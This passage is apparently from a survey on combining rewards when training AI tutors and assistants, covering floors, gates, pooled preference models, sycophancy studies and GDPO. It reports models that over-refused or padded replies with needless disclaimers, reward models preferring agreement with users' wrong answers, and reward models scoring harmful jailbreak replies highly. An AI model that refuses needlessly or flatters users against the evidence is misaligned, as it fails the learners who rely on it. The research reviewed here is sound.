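As a rises, the choice shifts from the option with the highest mean to the one with the highest floor. At a = 2, R has the highest score by a narrow margin, even when compared with mixtures of P and Q, because the function applies to each learner's gain before averaging.

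Maura-Rivero and colleagues adapted this function to train language models. Their Inada reward transformation, which they named after a set of conditions in economics, has a threshold τ and a penalty factor b:

- above τ, a score r becomes U(r − τ + 1);
- at or below τ, it becomes b(r − τ).

After trying several settings, they chose τ = 0, b = 2 and a = 1. With these values, a score of 3 becomes ln 4, or about 1.39, and a score of −1 becomes −2. They transformed only the harmlessness score, then added the untransformed helpfulness score.

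Suppose one answer scores −1 on harmlessness and 3 on helpfulness, and another scores 1 on both. Adding the scores gives each answer a total of 2. After the transformation, the harmful answer totals 1 and the other 1.69. But the harmful answer would win if its helpfulness score rose from 3 to 3.7, so the transformation penalizes harm more heavily without ruling it out.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, with this reward and compared it with a model trained on the plain sum. A larger model judged their answers. On harmlessness, it rated 55% of the pairs as ties and preferred the new model in 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, it preferred the new model in 52% of the pairs that were not ties. The new model was therefore less harmful, with no visible loss of helpfulness. The model trained on the plain sum padded its answers with disclaimers and cheerful stock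 phrases. For example, it added a medical disclaimer to a reply about hot dog toppings.

The evidence that diminishing returns caused the improvement is weaker. When the researchers removed them and kept the double penalty, the model still beat the plain sum in 65% of decided comparisons on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness. When they kept diminishing returns and removed the double penalty, the model mostly avoided answering and won only 7% of decided comparisons on helpfulness. The transformation also had tuned settings, while the plain sum gave both scores a weight of one, so better weights might have narrowed the gap.

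### Limiting a gap or raising a floor

A school that wants more equal results can limit the gap between groups or set a floor for each. Eaton and colleagues note an advantage of floors. If some policy gives every group the same reward, a max-min policy, which makes the lowest reward as high as possible, gives every group at least that much. Aiming for equality can therefore only match max-min or do worse, as style S does.

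*Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) compares the two approaches in a simulation. Each run had 150 students in two equal groups, and a controller decided how much help to give each student on each of 25 turns. The simulation tracked knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an invented "disparity" variable, which rises with help and drifts downwards in group 1. The disparity gap is the difference between the two groups' averages on that variable, so it does not measure learning.

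One controller had to make the forecast disparity gap zero. Another had to narrow the gap without letting either group's predicted average knowledge fall below what a reference controller would achieve. This second controller could use up to twice the reference amount of help on each turn. The next table shows the results for a weaker and a stronger drift, with help measured as the average absolute amount per student per turn, relative to the reference.

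| Drift | Rule | Cut in disparity gap | Knowledge, group 0 | Knowledge, group 1 | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Gap limit | 0.132 | −0.356 | +0.257 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | Floors | 0.122 | 0 | +0.277 | 1.61 |
| 1 | Gap limit | 0.228 | −0.564 | +0.221 | 1.39 |
| 1 | Floors | 0.157 | 0 | +0.213 | 1.61 |

The gap limit closed more of the gap, but partly by levelling down. At the stronger drift, group 0 lost more than half of the knowledge scale, even though the controller gave 39% more help overall. The floors prevented this loss but required more help. The comparison is not exact, because the gap limit's reference controller did not use group labels and the floors' reference controller did.

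The extra help was unavoidable under the simulation's assumptions. Suppose that help always raises knowledge, by the same amount for everyone. The floors prevent either group's total help from falling, and a fixed budget prevents the combined total from rising. Neither group's total can then change, so the gap can't change either. This result covers a single turn and one kind of help. It does not apply where a tutor can use the same time better, as Doroudi and Brunskill's adaptive program did by stopping practice that learners no longer needed.

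The choice of measure mattered more than the choice of rule. Group 1 was behind on the disparity variable but ahead in knowledge, so helping it widened the knowledge gap. When the controller with floors targeted disparity, that gap widened by 0.28 at the weaker drift and 0.21 at the stronger one. When Hounzinhin and colleagues aimed the same controller at the knowledge gap, the gap narrowed by 0.10 at the weaker drift and 0.18 at the stronger one, mostly because group 0's knowledge rose. This took only 9% and 14% more help than the reference, respectively. Without the floors, the controller closed about as much of the gap with no extra help, but group 1 lost knowledge.

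A much simpler rule did about as well. It gave every student the reference amount of help, plus a fixed extra amount for each student in the group that was behind. With the same total help, it narrowed the knowledge gap as much as the controller with floors did at both levels of drift, and by more at a still stronger level. The benefit came from directing extra help to the right group, which the school could have done without a constrained controller.

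### Noisy scores, missing labels and impossible floors

Rules that depend on the worst score are sensitive to measurement error. If gains vary as much as they did in the GRE study, the average for a group of 20 learners has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Suppose five such groups all truly gain 10 points. The lowest measured average will typically be about 5.8, and which group comes last will be random. A max-min reward would then push the tutor towards a different group each time, even though no group is actually behind.

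Gates have the same problem near their thresholds. With 20 learners in group B, a gate at 8 points would wrongly reject Q about one time in five, and wrongly accept P equally often. Larger groups help, as does a softer rule such as the soft minimum, a weighted average that gives each score r a weight proportional to exp(−r/T). The result is close to the lowest score when T is small and close to the average when T is large. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* includes the soft minimum among several less cautious alternatives to max-min, along with a rule that uses the boundary of the lowest third of the scores.

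Floors for groups also require the designer to know who belongs to which group. Hounzinhin and colleagues used records from Eedi, the learning platform involved in the trial of Google's tutor. Only 29% of pupils had a record of whether they qualified for extra funding because of disadvantage. Those pupils had answered more questions than the rest, and less accurately, so a floor based on them could miss what happens to everyone else. A floor for individuals needs no group labels, but it needs a reliable measure of each pupil's learning, which is harder to get.

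Removing group information from the model that predicts how students will do, as some developers do, does not solve the problem. When Hounzinhin and colleagues tried this with the Eedi data, the model predicted almost no difference between disadvantaged pupils and others, although the actual difference was 0.085 on a performance score. In the simulation with the stronger drift, a controller that planned with such a model widened the disparity gap by 0.136. Even the controller with floors widened it slightly when its model could not distinguish the groups.

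A floor may also be impossible to meet. If the floor were 12 points, which no style in the invented school reaches, the multiplier would keep rising, and the mean gain would count for less and less while group B stayed at 11. Capping the multiplier, as Eaton and colleagues do, prevents this, but the floor then becomes an ordinary weight. Hounzinhin and colleagues found that on about 6% of turns in the simulation's strongest setting, no allowed plan could close the forecast gap. A designer should check before training that the floor can be met, because a multiplier that never settles may mean the tutor needs more time or better methods.

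The timing of a floor can also cause problems. When the researchers applied the floors only to the end of each three-turn plan, the controller kept postponing the help needed to meet them, because it made a new plan every turn. Applying the floors to the next turn prevented this.

### How much the choice of rule matters

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* provides the strongest evidence that how scores are combined may matter little. The experiment used separate models to score answers on 12 principles, including factuality, toxicity and conciseness. It then trained GPT-2-medium, a small, older language model, using different ways of combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the lowest score, the median and the twelfth root of the product. GPT-4 judged the resulting models, and the differences between them were indistinguishable from noise. All of them clearly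 beat a model trained on a single overall preference score.

This is good evidence that measuring the objectives separately can help more than refining the formula that combines them, but it is weaker evidence about floors and gates. GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better overall, so a rule that prevented a rare but serious failure would hardly have changed the result. Many of the principles also agreed with each other, and when objectives agree, most sensible rules rank answers similarly. In the invented school the objectives conflict, and the choice between P, Q and R depends on the rule.

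Defenders of scalar reward can also point out that gates, max-min and diminishing returns all produce one number. These rules are consistent with Silver and colleagues' claim that a single number can drive training, and they work with ordinary training software. But the number is no longer a weighted sum of the original average scores. R wins under a gate, a capped gain or a steep enough curve because each rule acts on a session or a learner before the averaging. The designer must still measure each group's gains separately to calculate the reward. The separate scores are also needed to diagnose failures, because a total of zero doesn't show which condition the tutor failed.

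## Learning one reward from many people's judgements

Gates, floors and weighted sums all need scores. When no program can check a quality, such as the clarity of an explanation, developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between answers. These raters may want different things, so the reward model also merges several aims into one number. The weight each aim gets depends on who the raters are and which answers they compare, not on a designer's decision.

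### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that a rater chooses answer a over answer b with probability

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

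Suppose raters compare a direct explanation with a guided one, which leads the learner through questions, and 80% choose the direct one. If its score is higher by d, the average loss is

−0.8 ln σ(d) − 0.2 ln σ(−d).

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − 0.8, so the best fit has σ(d) = 0.8, which gives d = ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

Two different groups of raters would produce that number. In one, four fifths of the raters always want the direct explanation and one fifth always want the guided one. In the other, every rater is unsure and picks the direct one 80% of the time. A tutor that always explains directly would suit the second group fairly well, but it would fail the same fifth of the first group every time. Asking each rater about the same pair twice would reveal the difference, because nobody in the first group would change their answer, while 32% of the second group would. Ordinary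 training pools the choices without recording who made them, so it can't use this information.

Reinforcement learning can then nearly eliminate the style that a minority prefers. With a drift penalty of weight β, training multiplies the odds of the direct explanation by exp(1.39/β). If the starting model used both styles equally, the trained tutor uses the guided style in 20% of dialogues when β is 1, and in about one in a million when β is 0.1.

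### What pooled choices leave out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model never receives, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. In one hypothetical example, an assistant advises on college admissions and learns from its customers, 80% of whom have high incomes. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the assistant mention it less, which saves most students a little time but deprives the others of information they need to afford college.

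Choices don't show how much the information matters to each student, as an invented example illustrates. If the information is worth 10 points to a low-income student and −1 point to a high-income student, its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, and the assistant should include it. If it is worth only 2 points to a low-income student, the average is −0.4. Every student makes the same choice in both cases, so no method that receives only choices can distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limit holds in general, even with unlimited data. Gains on an unaided test have a common scale, which is a reason to prefer them to choices when judging a tutor.

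A reward model trained on pooled choices learns to rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. Suppose 60% of raters rank a direct explanation first, a guiding question second and a bare "try again" last. The other 40% rank the guiding question first, "try again" second and the direct explanation last.

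| Reply | Against direct explanation | Against guiding question | Against "try again" | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct explanation | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Guiding question | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| "Try again" | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The guiding question gets the highest score, although most raters like the direct explanation best. If the developer had left out "try again", the direct explanation would have scored highest. Including a weak reply that nobody ranks first can therefore change which good reply scores highest.

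The fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate against the other answers. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted average equals its actual average, and a higher score means a higher predicted average. The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

With Borda counts, people can also gain by lying about their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like "try again" better than the guiding question, the guiding question's count would fall to 40% and the count for "try again" would rise to 50%. The direct explanation would then win with 60%. Teachers who knew how a company would use their ratings might have a reason to do this.

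Pooling judgements does less harm when raters differ only by random variation of the same kind for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned reward then ranks answers in the same order as their average value. Average value is not always a better target than the Borda count, because a few people with extreme preferences could dominate the average, which the researchers warn could be dangerous. The Borda count tends to limit their influence.

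### A majority and a minority

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put a lower limit on how badly one learned reward serves a group with distinctive preferences. Suppose the group makes up a share η of the raters and chooses a given answer with probability p₁, while everyone else chooses it with probability p₂. The pooled probability is ηp₁ + (1 − η)p₂, which differs from the group's own by

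(1 − η)(p₂ − p₁).

If a minority of 20% chooses direct explanations 10% of the time and the majority chooses them 90% of the time, the pooled figure is 74%, which is 64 percentage points from the minority's preference and 16 from the majority's.

The proof carries this difference through two further steps. A small change in a reward model's parameters can change its predicted choices only slightly, so a large error in the predictions implies a large error in the parameters. If φ* are the parameters that fit the pooled choices and φ₁ are those that fit the group alone, then

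‖φ* − φ₁‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D),

where ε measures how far the group's choices stand apart from those of the others and D limits the size of the features that the reward model uses. The last step uses the drift penalty, under which each reward has a single best policy. A policy that is best for the pooled reward must then fall short on the group's own reward, and the guaranteed shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. The argument assumes unlimited data and a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features.

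Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but they measure each group's shortfall against a policy made for that group alone. If two groups want opposite replies to the same prompt, any single policy must disappoint at least one of them, however many reward models its developer trains. The theorem therefore doesn't show that separate rewards would remove the shortfall, though they can let the developer see which group bears it.

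Their method first sorts the raters into groups. It starts with one reward model per group, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats. It then trains the policy on whichever group's reward is currently lowest, which is the max-min rule. The designer has to choose the number of groups in advance.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them short. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short. The single reward therefore failed one group even though the two aims were compatible.

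The larger test used the language model Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups with contrasting tastes, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. For one pair, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size. When the first group was ten times as large, that accuracy fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's taste, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's, averaged over the three pairs.

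| Method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward, groups 1 to 1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Separate rewards with max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Balancing the raters while keeping a single reward gave the second group 7.5 of the 11.8 points it gained from the full method. The remaining 4.3 points may be chance, because each win rate comes from only 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points. A developer who suspects that a minority is under-represented could therefore start by recruiting more raters from it.

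Max-min is also difficult to apply to learned scores, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between them. Adding 5 to every score for one group changes none of the model's predicted choices, but it can change which group has the lowest score. Before asking which group of learners is worst off, the developer has to give the groups' scores a common zero, for instance by measuring each group's improvement over the same starting tutor. Even then, a point may not mean the same thing for both groups.

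### Who should judge a tutor

Learners and teachers are the obvious raters for a tutor, but they may want different things. In UK workshops, Jurenka and colleagues found that 60 learners, mostly university students, were often keen users of AI and willing to work around its faults. The 34 educators, mainly secondary-school teachers, were more sceptical and worried about false information, cheating and long replies that ignored a learner's level. These are attitudes to AI in general, so they don't prove that the two groups would choose different replies. In separate interviews, three adults learning to program said they didn't want a tutor to give too much away because they took pride in solving problems themselves.

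One person's objectives may also conflict. A learner who wants to finish homework tonight and pass an exam next month could rate the same worked solution differently depending on when the developer asks. A reward model that receives only the dialogue and the rating would treat the difference as noise.

Pedagogical experts sometimes disagree with scoring formulas too. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) scored tutors' replies to pupils' mistakes, using earlier researchers' labels for eight aspects of each reply. They gave weights of 1 to locating the mistake, guidance and coherence, 0.5 to identifying that there is a mistake and to making the next step clear, 0.25 to not revealing the answer and to sounding human, and 0.05 to tone. Four annotators then compared pairs of replies. On shared pairs whose total scores differed by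 more than 0.5, the annotators agreed with the formula 88% of the time.

The formula and people disagreed about how to reply to a pupil who had answered 99 when asked for 6 × 9 + 2. The formula gave its maximum of 4.55 to a reply that told the pupil to multiply before adding. It gave 3.30 to "Great try! What was your first step?", which people preferred. The formula gives the first reply full marks for locating the mistake, but adding first would have given 66, which doesn't explain the pupil's answer. Asking for the first step could reveal what went wrong.

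Petukhova and Kochmar used the formula to create 2,979 training pairs. They also had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite replies to be better or worse on chosen aspects, such as clarity or focus on the pupil's misunderstanding, which gave 11,346 synthetic pairs. They trained small reward models on different mixtures of these pairs and tested them on 414 pairs that people had judged.

| Training pairs | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Gemma 2, 2B |
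|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum only | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Synthetic only | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| All pairs | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Weighted sum plus better location of mistakes | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weighted sum plus better focus on the misunderstanding | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The accuracy of 0.74 came from adding one well-chosen group of 833 synthetic pairs. Using all the pairs brought no such gain. The gain appeared only in the smallest model and was the best result from a search over many combinations, all scored on the same test pairs. It is statistically significant without accounting for that search, but some of it is probably luck. Still, 0.74 is higher than the 0.64 and 0.68 of two general-purpose reward models with 8 billion parameters, 16 times as many as the smallest model.

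The annotators had degrees in computer science or language processing, so the results don't show what practising teachers or pupils would prefer. Macina and colleagues' reward model distinguishes expert from novice teachers well but scored only 0.69 on these pairs. Novices often write "try again" or "check your answer", so telling them apart from experts is easier than choosing between two competent replies.

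### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one model

Developers of general assistants deliberately combine two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, and hidden context affects both. In some pairs of replies in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful reply, and in others they chose the less harmful one. A model trained on both kinds of pairs is not given the criterion that raters used for each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part of the dataset and on the whole, then gave them pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into doing harm.

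| Training data and scoring | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful pairs only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless pairs only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, predicting a spread of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, using the low end of the spread | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model was worse at spotting harm than the model trained on harmlessness and worse at judging helpfulness than the model trained on helpfulness. The last two rows show the researchers' remedy, which is to predict a range of possible scores for each reply. A reply that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, because raters in the two parts of the dataset would judge it differently. Scoring each reply by the bottom 1% of its range more than halved the share of harmful replies that outscored the alternative.

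The ranges can also reveal hidden context. In one version of the method, differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpful pairs and 77% for the harmless ones, but only 53% for the combined data. A tutor's developer could use the same measure to find replies that divide raters, such as complete worked solutions, and then ask who disagrees and why. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

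Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, found another problem in the same dataset. An ordinary reward model gave the chosen replies an average score of −1.39 in the helpful pairs and −4.15 in the harmless pairs. Even the rejected replies in the helpful pairs averaged −2.26, well above the average for chosen replies in the harmless pairs. This can happen because each comparison concerns a single prompt, so the training data don't show how scores for different prompts should compare.

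Ouyang and colleagues argue that training on such uneven scores makes a model more helpful but less harmless. This is plausible if a developer selects training examples by their raw scores, since helpful examples would crowd out the rest. It is less of a concern in group-relative training, which subtracts each prompt's average score. They did not measure the harmlessness of any trained assistant, so the effect on behaviour remains a hypothesis.

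Their remedy adds a fairness term to the training objective. For each pair, it takes the margin a between the chosen and rejected replies, and one version of the term uses Jain's index,

J = (Σaᵢ)² / (n Σaᵢ²).

Two equal margins give an index of 1, and margins of 3 and 1 give 0.8. With this term, the scores for helpful and harmless data overlapped much more, while accuracy on the dataset stayed between 73.5% and 74.0%. "Fairness" here means how the model distributes reward over types of data, not fairness to learners.

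Ouyang and colleagues also added the fairness term to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the assistant on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. On a test of general quality that corrects for length, a Llama 3 model's win rate rose from 16.7% to between 20.5% and 21.1%. A simpler method that only discourages long replies reached 20.9%, so the fairness term may have helped mainly by controlling length.

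### Agreeing with the user

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user against the evidence. This is a frequent risk in tutoring, because pupils often propose wrong answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions for which each model gave the correct answer the highest score. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models scored agreement with it above the correct answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Training a tutor on these rewards could therefore teach it to confirm pupils' mistakes.

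Fein and colleagues partly corrected some simpler biases, such as a preference for confident wording, by removing one direction from a reward model's internal activity. This did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or brought other losses. A good tutor has to agree with pupils who are right, so a general penalty on agreement would also do harm.

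Raters may favour agreeable replies, but how much they do so depends on which raters the developer asks and how. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took three collections of human choices and subtracted how often raters preferred the less agreeable reply from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruits raters in five countries to study diverse values. Some of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

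The same researchers tested how the wording of a rubric affects training. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a language model write two rubrics for each, one favouring the value and one favouring its opposite. The rubric for supportiveness penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". After 1,000 training steps, small Llama models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the rubrics favoured these values and 36.9% when they favoured the opposites. After 10 steps, the gap was 0.3 points. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the result shows that a badly worded rubric can increase sycophancy but is weak evidence of how common the problem is. A rubric that asks a tutor to be encouraging should state that correcting a mistake is compatible with encouragement.

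Giving a model more information about the user can help with hidden context, but it can also make sycophancy worse. Across 14 models, adding a short profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points. An AI tutor may need to know that a pupil has struggled with fractions, but its developer should test whether this information also makes it less likely to correct the pupil.

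### Five terms for two kinds of failure

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) divide sycophancy into two failures. A model may drop a supported answer because the user claims authority, or it may ignore the evidence it was given. To separate the two, the researchers wrote 800 sets of prompts on mathematics, physics, politics and general opinions. Each set has one question and two passages of evidence that support opposite answers. A user asserts the first answer at three levels of authority, for example as a student, an economist and a Nobel laureate. The model should follow whichever passage it was given and ignore the user's status.

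For each passage, a model first answers without pressure, and this answer serves as the reference. A second program estimates whether a new answer implies or contradicts the reference. The reward combines five terms:

- pressure resistance, which is high if the new answer doesn't contradict the reference;
- context fidelity, which is high if the reference implies the new answer;
- position consistency, which applies only when the evidence opposes the user and rewards taking the evidence's side;
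- an agreement penalty for vague replies and for repeating the user's opinion;
- factual correctness, for mathematics and physics.

The total is a weighted sum, with the agreement penalty subtracted. Factual correctness uses the same formula as context fidelity, so on factual questions, including it only gives context fidelity more weight. The model first learns to imitate the reference answers, and group-relative training then uses the total.

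Mohsin and colleagues then removed one term at a time while training Llama 3.1. In the table, lower scores are better for drift under pressure and vague agreement, and higher scores are better for the other two measures. The original model's row covers only factual questions.

| Reward | Drift under pressure | Fidelity to evidence | Difference between opposite passages | Vague agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
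| All five terms | 0.031 | 0.182 | 0.421 | 0 |
| No pressure resistance | 0.155 | 0.175 | 0.408 | 0.007 |
| No context fidelity | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.413 | 0 |
| No position consistency | 0.037 | 0.171 | 0.243 | 0 |
| No agreement penalty | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.419 | 0.287 |
| No factual correctness | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.417 | 0 |
| Original model | 0.030 | 0.091 | 0.300 | 0 |

Removing a term mostly damaged the measure that corresponds to it, which suggests that the terms carry different information. But the measures use nearly the same formulas as the terms, which accounts for some of this pattern. The original model drifted no more on factual questions than the fully trained one. The imitation stage raised drift to 0.143, and reinforcement learning brought it back down. The fidelity measure calls for particular caution because the paper interprets high values as a sign of sycophancy in an appendix,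 but gives them the opposite interpretation in the main text.

A separate benchmark gives better evidence of improvement. Before training, the five models were sycophantic in 69% to 80% of cases where a user suggested a wrong answer. Training reduced each model's rate by about 16 percentage points, even though it included no prompts of this form. All five models were still sycophantic more than half the time.

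### Separate terms or better labels

The improvement on that benchmark doesn't show that separate terms are better than a single reward. Mohsin and colleagues add their terms before the training update, so the algorithm receives one number per answer. Their main comparison is with the original models, which had neither the new prompts nor the new training. Removing a term also removes its information, which a single reward model might have learned from suitable pairs, but the researchers did not train such a model.

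Results from the tutoring reward model suggest that better labels can improve a single reward. Every version produces one score, and the best version gained accuracy from pairs that isolated a particular teaching skill. The model did not improve with the full mixture of pairs, which suggests that the choice of pairs matters more than their number. In the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, balancing the raters also helped the minority considerably without a second reward model. In the rubric experiment, each pair of runs used the same algorithm and prompts, and changing only the judge's instructions affected how often the models agreed inappropriately.

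In the jailbreak test, a model trained on one objective alone judged that objective better than a model trained on both. This advantage also depends on labels, however, because training separate models requires knowing which question the raters answered. The result of the earlier experiment with 12 principles may likewise be due to extra information, because 12 separate judgements contain more than one overall preference does.

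A fair test of one reward model against several would train them on the same labels. Raters would judge each tutoring reply separately for guidance, accuracy and answer leakage, and the developer would train one model on the weighted total and three models on the separate judgements. If all the models learned their targets perfectly, adding the three scores with the same weights would reproduce the single score, and the trained tutors would be the same. Any difference would have to come from how easily the models learn. A third version could test whether keeping the scores separate allows a better rule for combining them, by using the answer leakage score as a gate, which the weighted total cannot reproduce.

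## What the training algorithm discards

Even with sound scores and a sensible rule for combining them, training loses information when it converts rewards to advantages. How much it loses depends partly on whether the algorithm adds the rewards before or after comparing the answers.

### Adding the rewards first

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the best-known form of group-relative training. Developers who have several rewards usually add them up and then calculate the advantage of answer i as

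Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R),

where Rᵢ is the answer's total, and the mean and standard deviation (std) are those of its rollout group. The division puts all prompts on the same scale, whether their rewards run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show what the training algorithm can discard. A tutor gives two answers to a prompt, and each answer earns one point for a correct explanation and one for withholding the solution, so its total is 0, 1 or 2.

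| Totals | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1.41 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Any two equal totals | The shared total | 0 | 0 and 0 |

With two answers, the advantage depends only on which has the higher total reward. An answer that is better on both objectives therefore gets the same advantage as one that is better on only one but still has the higher total.

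Some developers leave out the division. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and 1, so the two pairs of totals still get different advantages. But Liu and colleagues found that with more answers or more rewards, this change adds only a few distinct sets of advantages.

The reason is that subtracting the mean also uses only the totals. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to describe images, gives a proof for any number of rewards and at least three answers. If the scores of all the answers but one are fixed, the group's mean and standard deviation depend on the remaining answer only through its weighted total s, so its advantage is some function f(s). Any two reward vectors with the same weighted total therefore produce the same advantage.

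### Comparing the answers on each reward

Liu and colleagues propose reversing the order. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), first calculates a separate advantage for each reward k,

Aₖ,ᵢ = (rₖ,ᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ),

and then adds these advantages, with weights if the designer wants them:

Aᵢ = w₁A₁,ᵢ + w₂A₂,ᵢ + … + wₙAₙ,ᵢ.

Finally, it rescales the sums across all prompts in the training batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Without this step, some runs failed to converge. In the case with two answers, a lead on one reward now gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and a lead on both gives −1.41 and 1.41.

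Ye and colleagues prove that normalising each reward separately generally gives different advantages to reward vectors with equal totals, though the differences can be small. In an example they use, two answers score (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18). Suppose a third scores (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) or (0.9, 0.1), which all total 1. If the algorithm adds the rewards before normalising, the third answer's advantage is −0.58 in every case. With separate normalisation and equal weights, it is −0.06, −0.05 or 0.01, respectively. The update now differs across the three cases, but their order depends on the other two answers' scores, and a designer might rank them differently.

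Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. For tool use, they rewarded small models for calling the right software functions and following a set format. For mathematics, they rewarded models for answering correctly and using at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on a standard test of tool use, averaged over five runs, and on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The last two columns show the share of answers that broke the format or length rule.

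| Test and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Rule broken, GRPO | Rule broken, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 19.3% |
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| AIME, Qwen3 4B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. On AIME, all the trained models were less accurate than the original models, which had been free to write much longer answers.

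On programming tasks with two rewards, GDPO raised the code's test pass rate by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. With a third reward for code that ran without errors, pass rates were almost equal, but GDPO's answers broke the length limit less often and contained fewer bugs on all four benchmarks.

Some of the benefit may come from rescaling. In the tool-use task, the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness could vary six times as much. GDPO removes that difference. A larger weight on the format reward might have done the same, but Liu and colleagues did not test one in the tool-use experiment. When they removed only the division from GRPO, the 1.5B model reached 29.3% accuracy and never produced the correct format.

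In the image-captioning experiment, Ye and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate statements, complete coverage and good writing, with equal weights. Its score for correctness and completeness rose from 43.3 to 52.0 when they normalised each reward separately, but fell to 38.0 when they added the rewards before normalising. The difference is large, but here too, better weights might have improved the result of adding first.

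### When one reward is easier to earn

Separate normalisation did not stop the easier reward from dominating early training. In the mathematics runs with the 1.5B model, both algorithms nearly maximised the length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO later recovered more of the lost correctness, whereas correctness under GRPO began to fall again after about 400 steps.

Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length for the 7B model. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. As in the invented school, changing a weight can make little difference until it passes a threshold.

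What worked better was a gate that pays the length reward only when the answer is correct.

| Answer | Simple sum | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct and too long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

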